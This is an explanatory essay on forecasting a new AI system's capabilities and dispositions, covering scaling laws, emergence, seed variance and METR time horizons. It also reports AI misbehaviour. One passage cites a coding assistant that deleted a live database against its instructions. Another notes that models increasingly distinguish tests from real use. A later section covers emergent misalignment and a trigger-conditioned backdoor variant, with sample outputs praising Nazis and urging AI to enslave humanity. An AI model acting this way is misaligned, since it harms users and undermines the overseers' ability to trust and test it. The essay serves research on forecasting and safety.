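# Forecasting what a newly created mind will do from what it can do at first

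## What such a forecast claims and what it can be based on

A forecast of a new artificial intelligence's behaviour states what the system will do, based on evidence available soon after its developers build it. Companies make such forecasts, openly or tacitly, whenever they release a model. Writers on AI risk make much bolder ones about systems that nobody has built yet. Most of the evidence comes from tests of ability. But a system's later behaviour also depends on what it tends to do with its abilities, what its developers change after the tests, and how people respond to it. Tests of ability provide only indirect evidence about these factors.

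Suppose a developer has just finished training a language model, a program that learned from a very large body of text to produce text of its own. An airline will use the model as an agent, meaning that it will not only answer questions but also take actions such as looking up bookings, changing them and paying refunds. On tests that resemble real ones, the model scored 80% for airline service tasks, 70% for research tasks that need a web browser and 85% for programming problems. A year from now, the developer will have trained it further, the airline will have connected it to its payment system, and ten thousand copies will be talking to passengers at the same time. How much can anyone infer from those scores about what the model will be doing then?

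### Four things to forecast

The question can't be answered until someone specifies which of four things the forecast is about. A *capability* is what the system can do if it tries, such as rebooking a passenger across three connecting flights. A *disposition*, which researchers often call a "propensity", is what the system tends to do in a given kind of situation, whatever else it could do. For example, the model usually refuses when a passenger insists on a refund they have no right to. A *single action* is one event, such as the model's reply to a particular passenger on the morning of 3 March. An *outcome* is the state of the world that results from the system's actions and everyone's responses to them, such as how much money the airline loses to wrongful refunds over the year.

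The 80% score is an incomplete measure of capability. Suppose the airline test has 100 tasks and two models both score 80%. Model A solves the same 80 tasks every time and never solves the other 20, while model B has an 80% chance on every task. If each model attempts every task five times, model A solves the same 80 tasks all five times and never solves the rest. Model B solves practically all 100 at least once, since it fails five times running on only one task in about 3,000, but it solves only about 33 of them all five times (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Model B can therefore do nearly every task, but it has only an 80% chance of serving the next passenger correctly. Whether model A serves that passenger correctly depends on whether the request is among the 80 tasks it can solve.

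Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. If a model solves a task in a share p of its attempts, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which they average over all tasks. Model A would get 1 and model B would get 0.36. They ran 15 real models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on every task of two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Consistency was modest for all the models, including the newest, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. One benchmark, which simulated customer service, had only 26 usable tasks, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but they are enough to show that we can't assume an agent with a higher score is more consistent.

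Inferring a system's dispositions from its capabilities is even less reliable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a catastrophe, argues that proof of an ability reveals little about when or how reliably the system will use it, or whether the setting will allow harm to follow. Rabanser and colleagues cite a real case in which the company Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. It was clear without a test that the assistant could delete a database, but its users had no forecast of whether it would do so after they had told it not to.

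Dispositions also affect success differently from capabilities. The chance of success on a task rises steadily with ability. For dispositions, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a hill-shaped curve, in which a system does well within some range of a tendency and fails if it has too little or too much. Their simplest illustration is a system that likes red things and has to pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight fondness for red is enough to make the system choose the wrong pot, even if its arithmetic is perfect. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can be much fonder of red and still choose correctly.

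Standing instructions can also change a model's disposition without retraining. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave GPT-4o instructions that ranged in seven steps from very cautious to very risk-seeking, and the risk-taking they measured followed the instructions closely (a correlation of 0.94). A forecast that was right when it was made may therefore become wrong when the airline employee writes the agent's instructions next spring.

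In the tests run so far, taking dispositions into account has improved forecasts slightly. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained a program to predict which exam-style questions a model would get right, first from the abilities each question called for and then from the model's dispositions as well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, adding dispositions raised the score by 0.019 on benchmarks that were new to the program and made no detectable difference on familiar ones. Dispositions probably matter least on exam questions. The researchers expect a larger effect when models act over long periods or deal with people, but they have not yet tested this. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a forecaster who has watched a model only in tests may have learned only how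 it is disposed to behave in tests.

Forecasting outcomes requires still more information. Suppose the model refuses undeserved refunds 99.9% of the time and passengers demand 100,000 of them in a year. It will then grant about 100 wrongful refunds, provided that passengers keep asking as they do now. But a passenger might post wording that worked, and others might copy it. Because every copy of the model is the same, the wording would work on all ten thousand. Or a manager might notice the first few cases and cap refunds at $50. The forecast therefore depends partly on predicting what people will do. Sometimes, though, the outcome is easier to predict than the actions that lead to it. A chess program far stronger than its opponent will almost certainly win, even though the opponent can't predict its moves, a situation known as Vingean uncertainty.

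### Bostrom's three grounds

Since test scores alone support so little, a forecaster needs other grounds, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom offered three. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that nearly any level of intelligence could go together with nearly any final goal, but that this does not make advanced agents wholly unpredictable. Bostrom repeated his reasons in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

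A forecast can be based on an agent's design. If its makers can engineer it to stably pursue the goals they intended, anyone who knows their intentions can predict what it will pursue, even before it exists. A forecast can also be based on inheritance, because a digital mind built by copying a human brain in detail may keep the original's motives, although Bostrom warns that copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. The third basis is instrumental convergence, which means that almost any goal would give an agent some of the same reasons for action, such as a reason to stay in existence long enough to achieve the goal.

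Bostrom wrote about agents in general. Today's systems get their goals, if they have any, from training, and this changes how well each ground supports a forecast. A conventional program is a list of instructions, whereas a trained system learns to perform tasks without anyone telling it how (Aguirre, 2025, *Keep the Future Human*). The developers define a score, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers in the system, called weights, until the score improves.

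That considerably weakens the argument from design. The developers chose how to score the model but left the training procedure to determine its goal. Many different goals could have earned the same score in training, and so could a set of habits that doesn't amount to a goal. The developers' intentions are still some evidence, because they choose what to reward and retrain the model when they catch it misbehaving. But their wanting an honest agent supports the forecast that it will be honest only to the extent that similar training has produced honest agents before.

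Inheritance in the strict sense does not apply, since nobody has copied a brain. In a looser version, language models learn from human writing, and Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, think this is most likely why the models can take on recognisable personalities. They add that such personalities may shift from one questionnaire or language to another, at least in models that do not reason before they answer. Human writing comes from human motives, but a system can reproduce the writing without having the motives. The looser version therefore supports guesses about a model's manner and its behaviour in familiar situations, but gives much less support for guesses about situations that few people have written about.

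Instrumental convergence holds up best because it assumes nothing about where the goals came from. But it does assume that the system has goals and can plan well enough to see what would serve them, and Bostrom says it becomes more useful as the agent becomes more intelligent. For a newly trained model that scores 80% on an airline test, it supports very few predictions, and it could never be used to predict anything as specific as a refund policy.

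The list omits the basis of most forecasts about present systems, which is extrapolation from observations of the system and others like it. The omission is understandable, because Bostrom was writing about agents that nobody could observe. But extrapolation is not guaranteed to be accurate, and the only way to find out how accurate it is in a given field is to compare its forecasts with what happens.

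### How to score a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if somebody can check it, which is possible for "the model will solve this task on its next attempt, with probability 0.8" but not for "the model will be risky." The simplest way to evaluate many such forecasts together is to check whether they are *calibrated*, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives each of many events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen.

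The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, where 1 stands for "it happened" and 0 for "it did not". For a forecast of 0.8 the two possibilities are:

- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

The forecaster's score is the average over all forecasts, and lower is better. Rabanser and colleagues report 1 minus this average, so higher is better in their results. A forecaster should expect a worse score if she states any probability other than the one she believes.

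Calibration alone is a weak achievement, because a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing which tasks a model will solve. Suppose the airline model attempts ten tasks and solves eight. Anna knows only its overall score and gives every task a 0.8 probability of success. Ben has studied the tasks and gives 0.9 to the eight that the model goes on to solve and 0.4 to the two that it fails.

| | Forecasts | Brier score | Variance explained |
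|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.8 for all ten | 0.16 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.9 for eight, 0.4 for two | 0.04 | 0.75 |

Anna is perfectly calibrated and Ben is not, since everything he put at 0.9 happened and nothing he put at 0.4 did. Yet Ben is the one to ask. The last column shows why. *Variance explained*, or R², is the share of the differences between cases that a prediction accounts for. To compute it, divide the forecaster's squared error by the squared error of someone who always gives the average, and subtract the result from 1. Ben gets 1 − 0.04/0.16 = 0.75. Anna *is* the person who always gives the average, so she gets nothing. (On new cases the figure can even fall below zero, if the forecaster does worse than the average would have done.)

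Some real systems have become more like Anna. After every task, Rabanser and colleagues asked each model how confident it was that it had succeeded. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones, but on the benchmark of general research tasks they had hardly improved at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest had got worse.

### Two kinds of error

When a forecast is wrong, it helps to know whether more work would have prevented the error. Suppose a commuter wants to predict how late her bus will be. In the long run it averages 6 minutes late on weekdays, but traffic and weather make the delay vary from morning to morning, with a standard deviation of about 4 minutes. Her notes from one week average 9 minutes, so she forecasts 9.

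Her error has two parts. The scatter of 4 minutes would remain even if she knew the long-run average exactly. This is *irreducible error*, the error left over after the best possible use of the available information. The gap of 3 minutes between her 9 and the true 6 comes from having seen too few mornings. It is *learning error*, which also covers the case of a forecaster with plenty of data and a poor model. Measured in squares, the two simply add: 4² + 3² = 25, so she typically misses by about 5 minutes. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, a study of why children's later lives are so hard to foresee, give the general form:

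E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here Y is the outcome, X is everything the forecaster knows about the case, f(X) is the forecast, and E is the average over cases. The first term on the right is the scatter in outcomes among cases that look identical to the forecaster. The second is the squared gap between the forecast and the true average outcome of those cases.

A year of notes would bring the commuter's 25 down to nearly 16, but no amount of further note-taking would bring it below 16. A traffic app might, because mornings with the same traffic differ less from one another. What counts as "irreducible" therefore depends on what the forecaster knows. With the app, though, she has to learn a separate average for each kind of traffic from only a few mornings of each, so her forecasts may get worse for a while.

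Both problems are severe for the airline model. Lundberg and colleagues attribute irreducible error to events after the measurements, things nobody measured, and things measured too crudely. The model's further training and its link to the payment system come after the test. The developer can foresee part of this from the training plan, but an outsider with the same score table cannot. The test may also have left out long arguments with angry passengers. The measures of disposition are crude too. Romero and colleagues had a language model judge what range of a disposition each of some 8,400 test questions was meant to detect. It recovered the intended range exactly in 30.5% of cases and came within one step at both ends in 83.2%.

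Measuring more of a system's dispositions may lower the irreducible error, but it can also raise the learning error unless the number of comparable systems grows as well or someone finds a good reason to ignore most of the scales. Romero and colleagues, for example, provide scales for 28 dispositions, from risk aversion to need for power, with seven levels each. These scales allow for more than 10²³ different profiles, while Rabanser and colleagues had 15 models to learn from.

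A forecaster should first write down which of the four things she is forecasting, for what date, and what observation would settle it. She should then ask what the system will be able to do, because that limits everything else, and what it will tend to do in the situations it will actually face. Next she should ask whether it will be so much more capable than she is that she cannot predict its specific actions, and whether she has any evidence about its goals. She should forecast outcomes last, because doing so requires answers to all these questions and a forecast of how people will respond.

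## Predicting what the system will be able to do

What developers can predict best about a language model is its average error, which no airline passenger will ever notice. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, a model works through a huge body of text and keeps guessing the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its *loss* measures how badly it guesses. The less probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. As developers use more computing power, more text and more weights, the average loss falls along a smooth curve. Researchers call such regularities *scaling laws*, and a common form is:

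L(C) = L₀ + a · C^(−b)

Here C is the computing power spent on training, L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, and a and b are constants that developers estimate from small models. Every doubling of C therefore removes the same fraction of the loss above L₀. If a doubling removes 5%, ten doublings (about a thousand times the computing power) leave 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of that loss.

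OpenAI said in 2023 that it could predict some of GPT-4's performance from models that used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But it did not publish its method, and it conceded that some abilities remained unpredictable, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025).

### Smooth averages and abrupt abilities

The airline wants to know whether the model can rebook a passenger, and a forecast of the loss isn't enough to answer that. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple explanation of how the average loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities arrive abruptly. If a model has a thousand separate skills to learn, acquires each one all at once, and each accounts for a thousandth of its removable error, then its loss falls in a thousand steps so small that they look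 like a slope on a chart. When half the error is gone, a forecaster knows that the model has learned about 500 skills, but not whether rebooking is one of them. She can do somewhat better than guess, because models tend to start with the skills that their training text requires most often.

Three-digit addition is a well-known case. Berti and colleagues report results from 2022 in which a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. A forecaster who had only the first two results could have drawn a straight line through them (against the logarithm of model size) and predicted 32% for the largest model. She could also reasonably have fitted an S-shaped curve, since no score can exceed 100%, and predicted 99%. The line and the curve both fit the first two results exactly, so she could not have used those results to choose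 between them.

Addition is one of many tasks on which performance is hard to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined existing data on how task scores change with pretraining loss and found a close fit to a linear law only 39% of the time. It also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely change the trend.

Some of this unpredictability is learning error, which a better method can reduce. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a forecasting program that uses a model's loss on individual tokens instead of the average loss. Its mean error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, 44% lower than that of the usual S-shaped formula. However, that mean can hide a large error on a single task where performance jumps.

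Forecasters can also predict in two steps, first the loss from the computing power and then the task score from the loss. Berti and colleagues describe one such method, with relative errors of about 5% for a model with 7 billion weights and 10% for one with 13 billion. The second step is sound only if the training data stay the same. Under that condition, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a given pretraining loss corresponds to the same capability across models of different sizes and designs.

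Models with similar loss can differ in ability if they were trained on different data. Berti and colleagues report an experiment in which researchers further trained two copies of Llama 2, a public model, one on Basque alone and the other on a mix of Basque and 20% English. Both reached almost the same loss on Basque text, but only the copy trained with some English improved on the test questions, gaining eight percentage points in a short stretch of training.

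### The dispute over emergence

Jason Wei and colleagues made these jumps famous in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller ones, and they listed 137 examples. Performance typically stays near chance until models reach a certain size, then rises well above chance.

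Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. The argument is easy to reproduce. Say the airline's model has to copy a booking reference of ten characters, and each character has the same independent chance of being right:

| Chance for each character | Chance for the whole reference |
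|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Counting correct characters shows steady progress throughout, but a developer who counts only perfect references sees almost no change while the model's accuracy per character rises from 60% to 80%, and then sees what looks like a sudden new ability.

This is a good argument, but it is of limited use to the airline, because a reference with nine of its ten characters correct finds no booking. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out more generally, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, that the measure people care about is often all-or-nothing. Partial credit can also reward answers that are far from correct. Berti and colleagues give the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where the answer 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000.

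A forecaster can apply Schaeffer's argument by finding a finer measure, extrapolating it, and converting the result back into the score she needs. One way to get a finer measure is to have a model attempt each task enough times to detect a success rate of one in ten thousand, which a test with a hundred attempts would usually record as zero. Researchers have tried this only on models of up to 2.4 billion weights.

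Finer measures have not removed every jump. Berti and colleagues review work from 2024 in which jumps on two exam-style benchmarks remained when researchers scored the probabilities that models gave to the answers. Snell and colleagues saw the same on two benchmarks, including MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. By contrast, a statistical analysis of more than 5,000 public models found only gradual change on all twelve benchmarks it covered. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure explains some of the reported jumps but not all.

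### Training the same model hundreds of times

A single model's abilities can jump while those of the population of models change gradually. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found this in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, first circulated in 2025, by training the same small model many times and changing only the *random seed*, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Developers of large models can't afford to repeat training in this way.

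Zhao and colleagues trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers, which the models could add only if they had learned a general method. They also trained 250 models per size on a counting task, with practice up to length 30 and a test at length 60. At many sizes, most models either succeeded on the longer problems or failed badly, with few in between.

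This explains how researchers using the same training recipe can reach opposite conclusions about scaling. One who trains a single model at each size may get two failures and then a success, and will report a breakthrough. Another, using a different random seed, may get results from the same cluster at every size and report a smooth trend. In the addition experiment, the most common result jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful runs and their average score mostly rose gradually.

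The one real threshold was at three layers (the successive stages of processing in a network). With fewer layers, hardly any model learned the general method for addition. At three, a cluster of successful models appeared suddenly, well before success became typical. So there seems to be a minimum size below which the odds of success are about zero and above which they improve gradually.

Zhao and colleagues still found the two clusters when they rescored the addition models by their loss on the worst token in each answer. That measure has no cut-off between right and wrong, so Schaeffer's objection doesn't account for the clusters.

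They then tested a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights. Training it from scratch many times would have taken too much compute, so they reset its last layers at random and trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 differently reset copies for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near 0%. At 10%, the copies split into two clusters, one near 0% and the other at 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better. The split at 10% also appeared when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, and it was statistically significant (p < 0.001). However, the general training loss of the 80 copies had a smooth distribution with a single peak, which did not reveal the two clusters.

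The MMLU result is narrower than it sounds. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The clusters differed mainly in whether a copy had learned to answer in the required form, and much less in what it knew. The copies also shared nearly all their original training, so they only approximate 80 independent models.

The grammar experiment bears more directly on early tests. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a shortcut, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. Both rules turn "The dog can run" into "Can the dog run?", but the shortcut turns "The dog that can't swim can run" into "Can't the dog that swim can run?" Models with either rule scored about 100% on familiar sentences. On sentences like the second, models with the correct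 rule scored about 100% and models with the shortcut about 0%. Even when the training text was chosen to favour the correct rule, some random seeds still produced models that used the shortcut.

A single training run can't show how likely a model of a given size is to acquire an ability. Suppose 30% of models of some size would acquire it. If a developer trains one model and it succeeds, the usual 95% confidence interval for the chance of success runs from 2.5% to 100%, so she has learned almost nothing about that chance. If she trained 80 models and 24 succeeded, she could put the chance between roughly 20% and 40%.

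When the scores of training runs fall into two clusters, one for runs that succeed and one for runs that fail, a forecaster predicting the next model needs two numbers, the chance that the next run succeeds and the score it will get if it does. The average of the two clusters may not match the score of any real model. The split hardly matters for a model she already has, because she can test it. It is unclear how far this holds for the largest models. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison of training runs in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages regardless of the random seed, although a few runs differed substantially.

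### Warning signs inside the model

If the odds are hard to know in advance, a developer might still watch for an ability during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, tests this on very small models and one simple ability, continuing a repeated pattern. A model that has seen "A B C" and then sees "A B" again should predict C. Earlier research had traced this ability to two components that form one after the other, the first of which attends only to the preceding token.

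Howe trained 30 small transformers (the standard design for language models) with identical settings and different random seeds. The time at which the first component formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect ordering. The component formed a median of 975 training steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the run. The ordinary training loss predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps ahead, when the ability was already emerging.

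To check for false alarms, Howe built runs in which the ability could not develop, for example by removing all repetition from the training text. In the original artificial language, the alarm did not go off in any of the 10 such runs. Howe then designed a "trap" language in which looking back at the preceding token was useful in its own right, and there the alarm went off in all 10 blocked runs. A combined alarm, which also required the first faint signs of the behaviour itself, gave no false alarms.

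The timing rule also had to change, because halving the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, more than doubled the delay between the alarm and the ability. Howe replaced the fixed delay with a proportion. The new rule predicted that the ability would appear at about 1.19 times the time of the alarm, and it was right in all five runs of a fresh test.

Howe fixed the rules for these tests before running them, which is rare. Barez and colleagues note that in nearly all other work on internal warning signs, researchers found the sign only after the ability had appeared. But Howe recorded the rules in the project's own repository rather than with an outside registry. The numbers also can't be assumed to hold for large models. A developer can use the method only for abilities that she has named in advance and that have a precursor she knows, and Howe acknowledges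 that most of the worrying abilities have no known precursor.

A training run's history is most useful for forecasting early in the run, when there is little other evidence. Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *When does a network's training history predict its future learning*, forecast the final error of 1,560 small training runs. After 12 of up to 240 passes through the data, a forecast based on the run's history was 30% more accurate than assuming the error would stay at its current level. After 48 passes, they found no clear difference in accuracy between the two methods.

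### Evidence from related models

Some of the best evidence about a future model comes from giving today's models extra training. Snell and colleagues tried to predict when models would begin to beat chance on a task where every available model was still guessing. They *fine-tuned* the weak models, which means training them further on examples of that task. Fine-tuning allowed models to begin succeeding at a higher loss, when they were weaker overall, and more examples allowed even weaker models to succeed.

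To see how this becomes a forecast, suppose, with invented numbers, that models fine-tuned on 4,000 examples start to beat chance when their pretraining loss falls to 2.6, those with 1,000 examples at 2.5, and those with 250 at 2.4. Each time the number of examples is divided by four, the required loss falls by 0.1. An ordinary user doesn't fine-tune the model and might put five examples in the prompt. Going from 250 examples to 5 means dividing by four almost three more times, so the ability should appear in ordinary use at a loss of about 2.1. The scaling law then gives the computing power needed to reach that loss. Snell and colleagues do the same thing with a slightly more flexible curve.

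The predictions fell within 0.1 of the true loss on four benchmarks, and in some cases they worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Scaling laws for average loss can extrapolate much further. The method also requires examples of the task, so forecasters can't use it to anticipate an ability they haven't thought of.

A similar problem arises after pretraining, when developers *post-train* a model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to problems that a program can check. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, an October preprint, Duan (2026) asks whether anyone can predict which problems a model will get better at. Duan tested two base models, each with 1.5 billion weights, and 18 versions of them post-trained by various groups, on competition mathematics.

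The best predictor of what a new training run would improve was another group's finished version of the same base model. Its per-problem gains correlated with the new run's at 0.52 for one base model and 0.34 for the other. The best signal from the base model alone, such as the probability it gave to a correct solution, correlated at 0.36 and 0.17.

Those figures overstate the accuracy of both methods, because Duan subtracted the same estimate of the starting score from both sides of each comparison, and any error in it made the gains look more alike. With separate estimates, the finished version was still the better predictor, with rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.28 against 0.28 and 0.16 for the other method. But it explained only about 14% and 8% of the variation in rank, so most of what a single run will do remains unexplained. The advantage also depends on how closely related the models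 are, since the average gains on the two base models correlated at only 0.25. These results come from two small models and one subject.

### Why a low score may be wrong

An early test can understate what a system can do by failing to bring it out. In Zhao's experiment, some copies scored near 0% on four-option questions. Guessing would have given them about 25%, so ignorance alone doesn't explain the result. A score below chance usually means that something has gone wrong with the form of the answer.

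A model's performance also depends on how it is prompted. Berti and colleagues review a study that tested four older families of models on 22 tasks. With two exceptions, the models did little better than guess unless the prompt contained worked examples. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step raised scores on word problems considerably, but mainly in large models. So a technique that a forecaster tried on a small model and rightly dismissed may work on that model's successor.

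Missing tools have the same effect. Without access to the booking system, the airline's model can explain how to rebook a passenger but can't do it, so a test under those conditions will score its rebooking ability at zero.

Later post-training can also raise a model's scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that it can shift performance substantially with no change in the computing power used for pretraining. Partly for this reason, the paper estimates the best performance attainable at a given level of computing power rather than the average. A forecaster worried about a dangerous ability should do the same, because the most skilled user will get more out of the model than the average tester did.

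Solving an unfamiliar problem shows that a model can do it, but a failure may only be the result of a poor prompt. Before concluding that a model can't do a task, the tester should try several prompts with examples, supply the tools the real job would provide, and fine-tune a copy on a few hundred examples. If the copy still performs at chance, its failure is much stronger evidence that the model can't do the task.

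Capability can also decline. Howe found that one small public model learned to continue repeated patterns and later lost much of that skill, as an internal measure of it fell from 0.93 to 0.36. Further training can also change a model's dispositions, sometimes far beyond what the training examples covered (*emergent misalignment*), so a higher score next year doesn't mean the rest of the model's behaviour has stayed the same.

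### A trend across many models

Forecasting progress across the whole field, rather than for one model or task, requires a measure that can compare very different systems. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025.

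The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the rate depends on where one starts counting. METR's January figures imply a doubling every 196 days or so since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Extended for one year from GPT-5, they give very different forecasts for August 2026:

| Doubling time | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|
| 196 days | 13 hours |
| 131 days | 25 hours |
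| 89 days | 61 hours |

The faster rates did better in an early check. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Over that half-year, the three rates predict roughly 7, 9 and 15 hours. The comparison is rough because METR corrected its method in March, which lowered recent values by up to 20%.

After that, METR could no longer measure horizons reliably. Its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", and it considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. It described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust, and appears to have published no newer estimate by early October. Two of the three forecasts in the table are beyond what METR can measure, so nobody can yet say which was right. Even a reliable horizon of 12 hours would mean only a 50% chance of success on tasks of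 that length, which would be far too low for an airline, and it would apply only to tasks like METR's.

### A checklist for extrapolating abilities

The ranges below are those that researchers have tested, and a method may fail sooner on a different system.

| What to forecast | What to extrapolate from | Tested range | Signs that it has broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | Smaller models with the same data and recipe | Up to 10,000 times the computing power, by OpenAI's account | New runs drift off the curve; the developer changes the data |
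| A task score already above chance | Predicted loss, then the score at that loss | Models of 7 and 13 billion weights | Models with equal loss get different scores; the score flattens or falls |
| A task still at chance level | Fine-tuned weaker models | Up to 4 times the computing power | Fine-tuning no longer helps; seeds split into clusters |
| When an ability arrives during training | A known internal precursor | Small models, one ability | The alarm also goes off in blocked runs; training settings change |
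| Which problems post-training will improve | Another post-trained version of the same base model | Two small models, mathematics | The base model is different |
| Length of task completed half the time | METR's trend | Up to about 16 hours | Models reach the longest tasks; the rate depends heavily on the starting year |

Whichever row applies, the forecaster can test her method before she relies on it. She should use only the older models' results to predict those of the newest model whose results she knows. If she misses by 20 points over one generation of models, she should give a margin of error of at least 20 points for the next.

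## Predicting what the system will tend to do

The developer of the airline's model has two main sources of evidence about how it will treat passengers: the examples she trained it on and its answers to test queries before release. A 2025 experiment showed that the simplest forecast from the training examples can be badly wrong. That forecast is that the model will do more of what the examples show and otherwise stay the same. If its last round of training consisted of short computer programs, for instance, she would expect its programming to change but not its handling of refunds.

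### Training on insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues at the research nonprofit Truthful AI were studying whether models can describe habits they picked up in training. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple code and the reply contains a security flaw. Nothing in the data identified the code as insecure.

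The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as intended. When the researchers asked it to rate itself out of 100, it gave its code 15 for security and itself 40 for alignment, which is roughly how well it serves human values. The alignment score made them curious, so they asked it ordinary questions unrelated to programming. Some of its answers praised the Nazis or called for AI to enslave humanity, and one suggested poisoning a husband after a user said they had had enough of him.

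The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues named the effect *emergent misalignment*, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad example. Their paper came out in February 2025 and a journal version in 2026.

They also varied the training data to find out what was causing the effect. Truthful AI's director, Owain Evans (2025), in the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, described the main variants:

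| Training data | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| The same requests, answered with secure code | No misalignment |
| Insecure code that the user asks for and gives a reason for wanting | Practically none |
| Examples of complying with harmful requests | Practically none, though the model accepts more harmful requests |
| Insecure code only when a trigger appears in the prompt | Misalignment only when the trigger appears |
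| Number sequences sprinkled with 666, 911 and the like | Misalignment when the question's format resembles the training data |

The second row matters most to a forecaster. The replies still contained insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a computer security class. A developer who inspected only the replies would have had no reason to expect different results from the two datasets.

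Testing the data on a smaller model first could also have misled her. Quanta Magazine reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the effect at lower rates and that GPT-4o mini didn't show it at all unless the researchers asked for code. The newer GPT-4.1 showed it more strongly than GPT-4o. Evans suggested in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours that weaker models may not understand what is wrong with giving flawed code to an unsuspecting beginner.

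Other data do affect small models. Researchers at Imperial College London trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports, and got malicious answers 40% of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) reports that a model with 3 billion weights, trained on the same three kinds of advice, gave misaligned answers to unrelated prompts between 26.8% and 34.5% of the time.

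### What researchers had expected

Before publishing, Evans and his colleagues surveyed other researchers to see whether they could have predicted the results. According to his description, quoted in the blog post *on emergent misalignment*, respondents who didn't know the findings judged how surprising each result would be on a long list that mixed the real results with other possible ones. They found the real ones highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted this kind of generalisation either.

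He also called it "a little survey", and it was limited because respondents rated their surprise instead of stating probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score for them. But mixing the real results with invented ones was a sensible precaution against hindsight. The same blog post collects reactions from people who found the result obvious once they had seen it. One commenter said he really had predicted it, but his prediction was that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. He was right, but his forecast was too vague to use because it didn't specify which behaviour would change or in what direction. Another commenter had reasonably expected the model to become less capable in general and more inclined to hack when working with code, but this forecast missed the main result.

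Evans's explanation, which he considers incomplete, starts from the idea that the model is playing a character, the helpful assistant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one character in a thousand in the model's original training text is malicious in general, and one in a million is malicious only when writing code. If both would write insecure code equally often, then a character who writes such code is a thousand times more likely to be the first kind than the second. Training that makes insecure code more likely would therefore tend to strengthen the generally malicious character. A decent character would also write flawed examples if a teacher asked for them, which fits the second row of the table.

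Every example in the training data shows bad behaviour, so training doesn't penalise the model for becoming malicious elsewhere too.

### What a forecaster could predict now

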